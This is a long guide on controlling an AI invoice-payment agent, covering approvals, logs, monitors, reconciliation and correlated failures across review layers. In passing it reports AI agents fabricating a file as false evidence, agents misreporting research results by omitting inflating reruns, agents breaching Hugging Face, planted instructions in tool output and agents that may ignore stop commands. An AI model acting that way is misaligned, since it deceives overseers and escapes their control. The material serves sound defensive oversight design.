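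Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and in 2021 the trial court ruled that they could. The law firm Cadwalader's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer* (2022) reports that an appeals court set this ruling aside in September 2022, more than two years after the payment.

Nobody colluded, and as far as the findings show, each person did the job as they understood it. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. A different kind of check could have stopped it, such as software that compared the total leaving the bank with the $7.8 million due. For the same reason, the manufacturer's approvers should see the amount and account number that the bank will receive, not just the agent's entries in the accounting system.

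### How separation fails among agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share agreed rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The manufacturer is in the first setting as long as only its own agents are involved. If a supplier's AI agent answers the manufacturer's questions about a new bank account, the manufacturer controls only its own side of the exchange.

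Even within one company, assigning proposal and approval to two agents does not separate the duties if both log in with the same credentials. The payment system treats them as one user, so either agent can do both jobs, and the log will not show which one acted. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own identity, linked to a named person who is accountable for it, and never letting an agent use an employee's login.

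Giving agents separate identities does not stop one agent from asking another to do something the first is not allowed to do. Security specialists call the second agent a "confused deputy". Suppose the invoice agent cannot edit supplier records but can message an agent that can. The second agent may treat the message as a legitimate instruction from the company. Anthropic describes a similar problem in Claude Code, where the main agent's instruction reaches a helper agent in the place of a user's message, so the delegated task looks fully authorised.

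Anthropic therefore checks the task when an agent delegates it. Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking authority at every sensitive step and giving each helper narrower permissions than the delegating agent has.

Agents can also approve one another's payments in a circle. Two clerks would have to agree to do this, but agents can end up doing it just by accepting each other's work.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it was not real.

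The manufacturer can prevent circular approvals by giving each agent one role, either proposing or approving, for all payments. The payment service should reject approvals from any account that also has permission to propose. It should also require every approval to depend on a rule or a person outside the group of agents.

An approver that sees only the proposer's summary has little to check. A summary such as "Order matched, delivery confirmed" may be false but persuasive enough to lead a second model to approve the action. For this reason, Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier. It also hides what the agent's tools return, because that text could contain planted instructions.

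But an approver can also see too little. When Yang and colleagues gave approvers explicit rules but no tool results, the approvers missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations, often because the command contained only a job number and not the job's owner. With the results, they missed 4%. The manufacturer can reduce this conflict by having software fetch the order value, the delivered quantity and the date of the last bank change from the manufacturer's records. The approver then gets these facts in fixed fields, without any free text from the agent or the supplier.

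### What an approver would still pass

Suppose the manufacturer now requires an employee to confirm every change of bank details by calling a number it held before the request. People also approve payments above $10,000, but none of the 30 bad payments left by the gate is that large. The results might be:

| Failure | Left by the gate | Stopped by the call | Still paid | Why an approver passes it |
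|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same bill under a new number | 12 | 0 | 12 | Each invoice looks correct on its own, and the order has room for both |
| Goods only partly delivered | 3 | 0 | 3 | A delivery record exists, and the company allows late paperwork |
| Payment to a fraudster's account | 15 | 12 | 3 | The fraudster had already changed the telephone number on file, or has an accomplice at the supplier |
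| Total | 30 | 12 | 18 | |

The calls take 50 hours and cost $2,000 a month. They prevent $12,000 in losses, since the company recovers none of the money lost to fraud.

This control works only if employees make the calls. If they caught only 13.6% of the false requests, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about two of 15 frauds. The approval form should therefore require the number called and the name of the person who confirmed the change, and a second employee should call back a few suppliers each month.

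Requiring approval for every payment would catch few of the 15 duplicates and partial deliveries. Finding them requires comparing several invoices or waiting for later delivery records and suppliers' statements, and by then the company will usually have paid.

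## Detecting failures and stopping the agent in time

Even with a gate and telephone checks, the invoice agent still makes 18 bad payments a month: 12 duplicate bills under new numbers, three bills for goods that only partly arrived, and three payments to fraudsters. The manufacturer now has to find these after the money has left. It has five kinds of detective control to choose from:

| Control | What it can find | What it misses | Usual delay |
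|---|---|---|---|
| Log of every request and decision | What the agent asked for and which checks let it through | Actions outside the logged systems, and false facts in a correctly logged payment | None, but only if someone reads it |
| Reconciliation | Payments that disagree with an independent record | Errors that both records share | A day for the bank's statement, up to a month for a supplier's |
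| Automated monitoring | Unusual payments or behaviour | Bad payments that look ordinary | Minutes to hours |
| Sampling by reviewers | Faults that affect many payments, including kinds nobody expected | Most rare faults | Until the next sample |
| Reports from outsiders | Losses that an outsider notices, such as an unpaid bill | Mistakes in the outsider's favour | Often weeks |

### Keeping complete logs

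For each payment, the log should hold the agent's request, the gate's decision, any approval and the bank's confirmation. The systems that carry out these steps, not the agent, should write the entries. An accountant who finds one bad payment can then see which check let it through and search for others that got through the same way.

A log missing a third of its records can look much like a complete one. In the tests for *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing's log captured every action when the actions came one after another. It lost 9.66% of the records when two processes wrote to it simultaneously, 21.93% with four, and 31.32% with eight. Twelve lines were also damaged, and the software that read the log skipped damaged lines without reporting them.

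Jing fixed the fault by making the processes write one at a time and confirm that each record had reached the disk. After that, no records disappeared in five repetitions with up to eight processes, although each write took about 4.5 times as long.

A company that tests its log with a single agent would miss this fault. The fault would show up when the manufacturer ran several copies of the agent to clear a backlog, which is also when an error could do the most damage. At the loss rate for eight processes, about 157 of every 500 records would be missing. The accountant can check for this by numbering the records consecutively and comparing the number of logged payments with the number on the bank's statement.

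Searching a log also takes longer as it grows. At 50,000 lines, Jing's system took 0.68 seconds to find its oldest record, which a redesign cut to 0.23 seconds. At four records per payment, the manufacturer's log would reach that size in about five weeks. The delay matters if the gate has to search the log before each payment, but an investigator would not notice it.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

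The agent can also write a daily summary, such as "333 invoices processed, all matched". The summary is easier to read than a log, but it comes from the system that the control is supposed to check.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that shows how misleading such an account can be. Two agents, running on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training AI models. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

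Both agents implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. They had repeated near-identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Their transcripts showed that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and only for some measures. Sol left them out of its write-up.

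According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups described each method in detail and were not directly untrue, but they omitted that the method did little, already existed, or both. Checking each sentence for accuracy would therefore not have been enough, and people had to check the results themselves.

Two agents on one research task are too few to show how often this happens, and a payment summary leaves less room for exaggeration. But an agent could still truthfully report "all matched" after trying several orders for each invoice until one fitted. The manufacturer should take its totals from the payment service and the bank. Someone should look into any problem the agent's summary mentions, but a summary that mentions no problems is not evidence that there were none.

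### Reconciling with independent records

Reconciliation compares two records of the same events, ideally kept by different parties. Each morning, the accountant compares the bank's statement with the payments that the payment service authorised. This finds payments that bypassed the service, amounts that changed after authorisation, and authorised payments that never went out. The comparison would miss all 18 bad payments, because the company authorised them and the bank made them as instructed.

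The accountant therefore also needs to compare payments with one another. A list of similar amounts paid to the same supplier within 60 days might reveal eight of the 12 duplicates. That would leave ten wrong payments: four duplicates, three partial deliveries and three frauds.

Suppliers' monthly statements could expose most of these failures. A duplicate payment appears there as a credit, and a payment that went to a fraudster appears as an unpaid invoice. The statement is useful because neither the agent nor the manufacturer's staff wrote it, but it may arrive a month after the payment.

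### Automated monitoring and false alarms

A monitor is software that reads the log and raises an alert when something looks wrong. It may use fixed rules, statistics or a second model. OpenAI uses a model to review its internal coding agents, and IT Brief UK reports that the review covers both their tool use and their internal reasoning. The model reviews a session within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to people.

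The 30 minutes begin only when the session ends, so an agent that goes wrong early in a six-hour session could continue for most of the day. The manufacturer starts a new conversation for each invoice, which would keep the delay close to 30 minutes.

Speed is of little use if most alerts are false. Suppose ten wrong payments remain among the month's 10,000, and a monitor catches 90% of wrong payments while wrongly flagging 2% of good ones. The month's alerts would be:

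- real alerts: 90% of 10, or 9;
- false alerts: 2% of 9,990, or about 200;
- total: about 209.

Only one alert in 23 is real. Checking each alert takes ten minutes, which adds up to 35 hours a month and costs about $1,400. An employee who dismissed every alert unread would be right 96% of the time, so the habit would be easy to form and hard for a supervisor to notice.

Reducing false alerts helps more than catching the last bad payment. If the monitor flagged 0.2% of good payments instead of 2%, it would raise about 29 alerts, and nearly a third would be real. If it instead caught all ten bad payments but still flagged 2% of good ones, the company would have 210 alerts to check.

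A stricter alert threshold reduces false alarms but usually lets more bad payments through. The manufacturer can often do better by giving the monitor more information. For example, new bank accounts are common, and so are invoices from suppliers that have been inactive for a year, but the two together are rare enough to justify a phone call.

### Sampling and reports from outsiders

Reviewing 200 randomly chosen payments a month, at ten minutes each, takes about 33 hours. If ten out of 10,000 payments are wrong, the sample has only an 18% chance of including at least one of them. If a fault affects 2% of payments, the chance rises to 98%.

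Random sampling is a good way to learn that a control has stopped working, although it is likely to miss the last few bad payments. A person reviewing the sample may also recognise a kind of error that no rule covers. The reviewer can add some higher-risk cases, such as payments just below the approval limit, but should keep part of the sample random because a fraudster may avoid whatever looks risky.

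Suppliers can find failures that don't appear in the company's own records. If a payment goes to a fraudster instead of the supplier, the supplier will eventually ask why its invoice is unpaid. But a supplier that receives $18,000 instead of $1,800 has less reason to report the error.

The manufacturer should also send complaints about missing money to an employee who does not rely on the agent's answer. Its agent can email suppliers, so it might otherwise handle a complaint itself, find that the payment went through, and assure the supplier that everything is in order.

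### What a delay costs

Ten scattered errors cost about $10,000 a month. A fault that affects every payment, such as a software update that matches suppliers with the wrong bank accounts, costs more the longer it runs.

So far the agent has paid about $500,000 on each working day. Suppose the manufacturer lets it run day and night instead, so that the same $10 million is spread evenly over a 30-day month. If every payment is wrong, the most it can lose before the next check is:

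| Time between checks | Largest loss before the check |
|---|---|
| One hour | $14,000 |
| One day | $333,000 |
| Two weeks | $4.7 million |

If the fault starts at a random moment, the average loss is half as large. The hourly check can be very simple, because when every payment is wrong, looking at any one of them reveals the fault.

Checking one random payment an hour also limits the damage from smaller faults. If 5% of payments are wrong, the check takes 20 hours on average to select a wrong one. By then, wrong payments total about $14,000, roughly the amount lost in one hour of the larger fault. This works only if the person or program doing the check can recognise a wrong payment, which may require the supplier's original bank details.

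These figures also assume that someone stops the agent as soon as the check finds a problem. If an hourly check raises an alert at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 8 a.m. on Monday, the agent runs for another 62 hours and pays out about $861,000. The $600,000 daily ceiling does not stop it, because the agent never pays more than $333,000 in a day.

### Alerts that nobody followed up

In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered a fraud that cost it €4.9 billion. One of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had made enormous unauthorised bets on the stock market and hidden them behind fictitious trades that seemed to offset the risk. He usually cancelled these trades before anyone had to confirm them.

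Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's internal inspectors, lists 74 alerts about Kerviel's trading between June 2006 and January 2008. The inspectors linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten. Thirty-six of the 39 came before January 2008, when Kerviel built the €49 billion position that led to the bank's loss.

Staff had mostly followed their procedures. When they noticed an anomaly, they asked Kerviel about it, and he gave an explanation, sometimes backed by a forged email, or cancelled the trade. The procedures did not tell staff to verify his answer or inform their own superiors, and staff generally did neither. Accountants who compared records between companies in the group found discrepancies of up to €1.1 billion, accepted that a data-entry error had caused them, and did not report them to their superiors.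 Risk staff raised 25 of the alerts and blamed them on recurring problems with recording trades. They told Kerviel and his immediate superiors about breached limits and made sure the figures returned to normal, but did nothing more.

In auditors' terms, these controls had reasonable operating effectiveness but poor design effectiveness. They required staff to clear each discrepancy, and cancelling a false trade cleared it. In April and May 2007, middle-office staff, who support and check the traders, also reported anomalies to Kerviel's superiors, who did not react.

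Other information never reached anyone who could use it. A monthly breakdown of deposit costs, which would have revealed Kerviel's unusually large share, went only to a manager five levels above him. Back-office staff checked that the bank and its clearing broker agreed on the amounts due, but nobody was assigned to check whether those amounts made sense. In November 2007, Eurex, a derivatives exchange, sent the bank a letter that asked, among other things, about purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours. The staff who handled the letter accepted Kerviel's explanation.

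The fraud came to light after accounting staff found that eight of his trades had an abnormally large effect on the bank's capital requirements. This time they investigated further and met with him.

The bank was investigating itself, although Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) notes that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers reviewed the inspectors' work. The list also covers only one trader. If the same staff were clearing thousands of harmless anomalies, the 39 important alerts would have been much harder to recognise then than they are in hindsight.

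Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also missed warning signs in 2026, before AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says the company learned of the breach only about a week after it happened.

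Every alert at the manufacturer needs a named employee to resolve it, a deadline, and a rule about what counts as an answer. An explanation from the agent should never be enough to close an alert, just as Kerviel's own explanations should not have been. The employee needs evidence from another source, such as a delivery record or a call to the supplier. Repeated alerts about the same supplier should go to a manager even if each one has a plausible explanation.

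### Stopping, reversing and delaying

The agent may not follow an instruction to stop. A reliable stop takes effect in the payment service, which suspends the agent's account and cancels its unused authorisations. Someone must have the power to stop the agent this way at any hour without asking for permission. Stopping the agent for a day delays about 333 payments, which is usually a minor nuisance, but letting a serious fault run for a day could cost $333,000.

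The payment service can also stop the agent automatically, but doing so at each of the 209 alerts a month would mean about seven stops a day, almost all of them unnecessary. For a single suspicious invoice, holding payments to that supplier is enough. The service could stop all payments when a random check finds a wrong account number, or when nobody has answered a serious alert within an hour.

After stopping the agent, staff should correct the records before they try to recover the money. If a supplier's file still contains a fraudster's account, the next payment will go there too. Staff should then search the log for other payments affected by the same fault, since an alert often identifies only one. They need a copy of the records that the agent cannot change so that they can restore them. Even so, the company will probably recover little of the money sent to fraudsters.

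Delaying payments makes recovery less important. Most invoices are not due for weeks, so the payment service could hold each approved payment for a day. The morning reconciliation and the monitor would then check payments while the company can still cancel them, so both would become preventive controls.

The delay also affects whether the monitor is worth its cost. If its alerts arrive after the fraudsters have moved the money, the manufacturer spends $1,400 a month and recovers nothing from the three frauds. Catching 90% of those frauds while the payments are still on hold saves $2,700 a month on average. A longer hold on the first payment to a new account would give the supplier time to respond to a notice sent to its old contact details, but the company may lose some early-payment discounts and would need a way to release urgent payments sooner.

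### When detection cannot replace prevention

Detection is enough only if the company can find the failure and stop or reverse it before the harm becomes permanent. The company may have a week to correct a wrong entry in the accounts and a few hours to recall a payment to a fraudster, but no time to contain a leak of confidential prices.

Some losses are too large to risk even once. A daily report would reveal a mistaken payment of $10 million within a day, but the manufacturer might not survive until the bank returned the money. A limit on payment size has to block that payment before it is sent, however good the reports are.

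Detection also fails when a harmful action leaves no independent trace. If the agent can read the whole price list and send email through an unlogged channel, it could leak the prices, and no reviewer would find the leak by examining payments. The manufacturer should close that channel and let the agent read only the prices it needs for the current invoice.

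## Deciding how many layers to use and making them independent

The manufacturer now has a gate, telephone checks, a morning reconciliation and a monitor. The value of another control depends on how many of the bad payments missed by these four it would catch. It would often catch a far smaller share of them than its overall success rate suggests, because it may miss the same payments that the existing controls do.

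### Cushing's reliability model

Accounting researchers began working on this calculation in the 1970s. Cushing (1973), in *A mathematical approach to the analysis and design of internal control systems*, borrowed methods that engineers use to work out how reliable a machine is from the reliability of its parts. *The Accounting Review* published the model in 1974. For a payment system, reliability is the probability that a payment is right after the controls have acted. The model for a single control uses five probabilities:

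- p: the payment was right before the control acted;
- P(e): the control signals an error when there is one;
- P(c): someone corrects the error after the signal;
- P(s): the control stays silent when the payment is right;
- P(d): someone recognises a false alarm and leaves the payment as it was.

Vasarhelyi (1980), in *A Taxonomization of Internal Controls and Errors for Audit Research*, reproduces the formula, which for one control comes to:

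R = p × P(s) + p × (1 − P(s)) × P(d) + (1 − p) × P(e) × P(c)

The three terms each cover one way a payment can end up right. The payment was right and raised no alarm, it was right and someone dismissed a false alarm, or it was wrong and someone corrected it.

In the invoice example, 9,900 of 10,000 payments are correct before any control acts, so p is 0.99. Suppose a control gets 80% of bad payments corrected and raises a false alarm on 3% of good ones, and staff resolve every false alarm properly. (All rates for the manufacturer in this section are invented.) The reliability is then 0.9603 + 0.0297 + 0.008 = 0.998, which leaves 20 bad payments in 10,000.

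With several controls, the reliability after one control becomes the starting point for the next:

Rⱼ = Rⱼ₋₁ × P(sⱼ) + Rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − P(sⱼ)) × P(dⱼ) + (1 − Rⱼ₋₁) × P(eⱼ) × P(cⱼ)

Here j is the control's place in the sequence, and R₀ is p. If there are several types of error, the model calculates a reliability for each and multiplies them.

In the model, a control can create errors. Suppose staff mishandle one false alarm in ten, for instance by cancelling a payment that was due. The first control reduces the 100 bad payments to 20 but spoils about 30 good ones, leaving 50 errors. A second control that catches half of all errors, with the same rates of false alarms and mishandling, would remove 25 errors and add 30, raising the total to 55. An unpaid supplier usually costs less than a payment to a fraudster, but the formula counts each as one error.

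### What the model assumes

The formula assumes that a control's success rate does not depend on what earlier controls did. For example, a control that catches half of all bad payments must also catch half of those that two earlier controls missed. Multiplying the results for different types of error also assumes that those errors occur independently.

Vasarhelyi reports that Bodnar questioned these assumptions in 1975. Bodnar accounted for human unreliability and for whether controls work one after another or side by side, but did not settle how to handle controls or errors that are not independent. Collusion is the obvious difficulty. If a clerk and a supervisor are stealing together, requiring the supervisor's approval won't stop any of the clerk's thefts, even if it catches honest mistakes.

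Accountants also had practical objections. Gal (1985), in *Using Auditor Knowledge to Formulate Data Model Constraints*, notes that models of this kind need probabilities that people can estimate only subjectively. The models also leave out things that are hard to quantify, such as the quality of the control environment, and the professionals who evaluate controls had mostly not adopted them.

The probabilities are easier to find for AI agents than for clerks, because a company can run the same test hundreds of times. But independence is a bigger problem, since several layers may use copies of one model or read the same database.

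### When every layer relies on the same record

Suppose the manufacturer has three layers that miss 20%, 50% and 10% of bad payments. If they fail independently, the calculation is simple:

1. The first layer misses 20% of 100, leaving 20.
2. The second misses 50% of 20, leaving 10.
3. The third misses 10% of 10, leaving 1.

Suppose a fraudster has falsified the supplier record used for ten of the 100 bad payments. (The earlier tables had 15, but ten makes the arithmetic easier.) All three layers look up the supplier's account number in that record, so all three pass all ten payments. The falsified record is a common cause, meaning one fault that makes several layers fail together.

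The other 90 bad payments go through the layers as before, and 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1% of them get past all three, or 0.9 on average. Adding the ten gives 10.9 bad payments a month, nearly 11 times the original estimate.

The company could add a second approver who also misses 50% of ordinary errors and reads the same supplier record. That would reduce the remaining ordinary errors from 0.9 to 0.45 but catch none of the ten frauds. Or it could telephone the supplier on an independently obtained number whenever someone asks to change the supplier's bank account. If the calls catch eight of the ten frauds, two remain, along with the 0.9 ordinary errors, which the calls don't cover.

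| Controls | Ordinary errors left | Falsified-record errors left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Three layers | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Three layers and a second approver | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| Three layers and a call to the supplier | 0.9 | 2 | 2.9 |

At least ten bad payments will get through as long as every layer relies on the falsified record, however many layers the company adds. Even if only one of the 100 bad payments rested on a false record, 1.99 would get through on average, about twice the number expected if the layers were independent. As the layers get better at catching ordinary errors, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from the failures they have in common.

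### Programs that failed together

People who work separately can make the same mistake because the same part of a task is hard for all of them, so their mistakes can have a common cause even without a shared database.

Software engineers once hoped to avoid this with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and the computer follows the majority. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on another million.

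Six versions of the program never failed, and the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected if failures had been independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at the limited precision the program used. Knight and Leveson did not think the instructions were to blame, and the faults they analysed occurred at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as other programmers.

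Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small program, and they did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method still objected, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the original instructions to agents that used 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains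 them.

Ron and colleagues also measured how much redundancy helped. They formed every group of three programs and counted a group as failing when at least two of its programs failed. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times.

Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. Voting did little about shared mistakes. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a group of three failed 419 times. A second or third layer can therefore protect well against one unusually poor layer, but only weakly against an error that most layers make.

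Differences in difficulty alone can make approvers miss the same bad payments more often than they would if their misses were independent. Suppose half of all bad payments are easy to spot and any approver misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and any approver misses 90%. Each approver then misses 50% overall. Even if two approvers never speak to each other, 1% of the easy payments and 81% of the hard ones get past both, which is 41% overall. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 25%.

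### How often different models make the same mistake

Researchers have measured shared errors most often on tests with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models on one public leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a benchmark on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

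Forecasts show the same tendency. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by three models from different companies and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from other research, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

The research closest to the manufacturer's problem concerns models that judge other models' work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten model judges choose the better of two answers, and calculated how many independent judges would provide as much statistical information:

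effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.21, ten judges provided about as much independent information as 3.5 judges with uncorrelated errors. The formula does not predict how often the panel's majority will be right.

Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

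If two approvers each miss a share m of bad payments and their errors correlate at r, both miss a share of m² + r × m × (1 − m). At this correlation of 0.56, two approvers who each miss 50% would both miss 0.25 + 0.14 = 39%. The second approver would catch only 22% of what the first one missed, although it would catch half of all bad payments on its own. In the invoice example, adding it would reduce the total from 10.9 to 10.7, compared with 10.45 if their errors were independent. The correlation was measured on judging answers, which is a different task from approving payments, so the manufacturer would need to measure its own.

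Adding models to a panel helps little when their judgments are correlated. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how two sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and with the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. The best single model matched or beat the panel on all three sets of questions.

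Even when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But adjusting for how much people disagreed removed only 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

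### Changing the model

Using a different model makes a layer more independent, but how much depends on how the models differ. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs written by 12 models for 224 problems and combined by majority vote. Groups of five achieved 44% of the improvement possible if their failures had been independent, compared with less than 30% for groups whose programs all came from one model. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request. A company that runs the same model with two different prompts therefore probably gains little independence.

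Using a model from another provider may not make a layer independent either. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, errors by leading models from different providers correlated at 0.42, about the same as errors by three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Errors by a leading model and a smaller open model correlated at only 0.07.

A reviewer that makes different mistakes is useful only if it is good enough at the task. Adding five smaller models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

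Most of these experiments counted votes, but any one of the manufacturer's layers can stop a payment, which makes shared errors less damaging. In the Colombian test, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote overrides a lone model that has detected a problem, whereas the manufacturer's design lets a single objection hold the payment.

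Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if their results differed. This design suits any system with a safe state to fall back on. Holding a payment for a day is usually safe, so the manufacturer can do that when two checks disagree. But it gets no warning when both checks make the same mistake.

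### The cost of more vetoes

When any layer can stop a payment, each layer adds false denials. If three layers each independently block 3% of good payments, a good payment has a 91.3% chance (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97) of passing all three, so together they block 8.7% of good payments.

About 865 of the manufacturer's 9,900 good invoices would be wrongly held each month. Sorting them out at ten minutes each would take 144 hours and cost about $5,800. A single gate would wrongly hold 297, at a cost of about $2,000.

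If the three gates all blocked the same unusual invoices, they would block only 3% in total. But they would probably also miss many of the same bad payments. More independent layers therefore tend to catch more errors but also delay more good work.

The manufacturer can avoid most of these delays by applying a new layer only to a small group of risky actions. The telephone check applies to about 200 changes of bank details a month. Even if it wrongly delayed 3% of the genuine changes, it would hold up about six a month.

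### When extra layers reduce safety

In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards to protect nuclear sites could make them less secure. His reasons can also apply to AI agents. Extra safeguards can share or introduce faults, people may do less because they expect others to act, and an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks.

Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can lower a system's reliability simply because it adds components that can fail. A second model that reviews invoices needs access to them, which creates another way for prices to leak. If each of five layers independently had a 1% chance per year of exposing its login details, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be 4.9%.

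Shirking can cancel the benefit of a second approver. Suppose one careful person misses 50% of bad payments. If two people each relax because the other is checking, and each misses 75%, then both will miss the same bad payment 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75) even if their errors are independent, which is worse than one careful approver. A similar effect is possible with models, although they do not get lazy in the way people do. Lijo's AI reviewer mostly stopped looking things up when told that errors were rare.

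Overconfidence does harm by leading the people who set the agent's limits to loosen them. If a new layer halves the rate of bad payments and the manufacturer responds by letting the agent handle three times as many invoices, the number of bad payments rises by half. The larger volume may be worth it, but the company should compare the benefit with the higher losses, not the lower rate.

There are good answers to much of Sagan's argument. Ron and colleagues found that groups of programs failed less often on average than single ones, even though the programs shared faults. A rule-based gate applies the same rules whether or not someone checks its decisions later. In Jing's tests of agents' commands, a sandbox stopped many attacks that the gate had let through. Sagan's argument is strongest against adding more of the same kind of safeguard, particularly more people who approve the same request,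 and weaker against adding a layer that works differently and that nobody uses as a reason to relax another control.

### Making the layers independent

Separately made layers often share errors by accident, so a company has to look for what the layers have in common. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers work out which failures could affect several parts at once and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make their designs different. One aircraft crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a system that had been tripled for safety.

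The manufacturer can do this by listing what each of its controls depends on:

| Control | Information | Method | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Orders, delivery records and supplier records | Fixed rules | IT department |
| Monitor | The same records and the payment log | Language model | IT department |
| Morning reconciliation | Bank statement and list of authorised payments | Comparison | Accountant |
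| Call about new bank details | The supplier, on a number held before the request | Conversation | Accounts employee |
| Check of suppliers' monthly statements | The suppliers' own books | Comparison | Accountant |

A falsified supplier record affects the gate and the monitor. The reconciliation also misses it, because the payment service takes the account number from that record and the bank pays that account as instructed. Only the call and the suppliers' statements use information from outside the company, and the statements arrive after the payment has been made.

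Layers should usually differ first in their data source, because even a skilled reviewer cannot spot a false account number by checking it against the same false record.

Next, the company should vary the method each layer uses. A fixed rule and a language model are likely to fail for different reasons, since a rule fails on cases nobody wrote into it, while a model can misjudge even cases its instructions cover. If two layers must both be models, they should differ in more than their prompts, and the company should test whether they make different mistakes.

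Different people should also be responsible for different controls. An accountant who runs two checks may miss both when ill for a week, and may make the same wrong assumption in each. Using different people is not always enough. The three people who approved Citibank's Revlon payment all had the same mistaken belief about the software. It helps if the people running the checks were trained separately or look at different evidence.

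The company can then test how much two layers overlap by giving both the same 100 bad invoices, including those that the earlier layer would normally have stopped. If the layers are independent and each misses ten, they should miss about one in common. If they miss six in common, they clearly share a weakness, which the company can probably identify by examining those six invoices.

Such a test can reveal a large overlap but cannot prove that there is none. To be 95% confident that two layers together miss no more than one bad payment in 10,000, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 test cases with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical software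 needs. A company whose safety case depends on multiplying several small failure probabilities together should assume that the true risk is higher than the product.

### Choosing the next layer and knowing when to stop

The next layer should address the largest remaining source of loss. With three layers in place, the manufacturer still makes 10.9 bad payments a month, ten of them because of falsified records. A control that doesn't address those ten can prevent at most 0.9 bad payments a month.

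The company can then compare what each option saves with what it costs. At $1,000 per payment, the second approver saves at most $450 a month by stopping 0.45 payments, and less if suppliers return money they received by mistake. A model approver at $0.22 per decision, as in Jing's experiment, costs about $2,200 a month for 10,000 invoices. If it also wrongly held 3% of good invoices, sorting those out would cost nearly $2,000 more. By comparison, the calls cost $2,000 and prevent $8,000 in losses.

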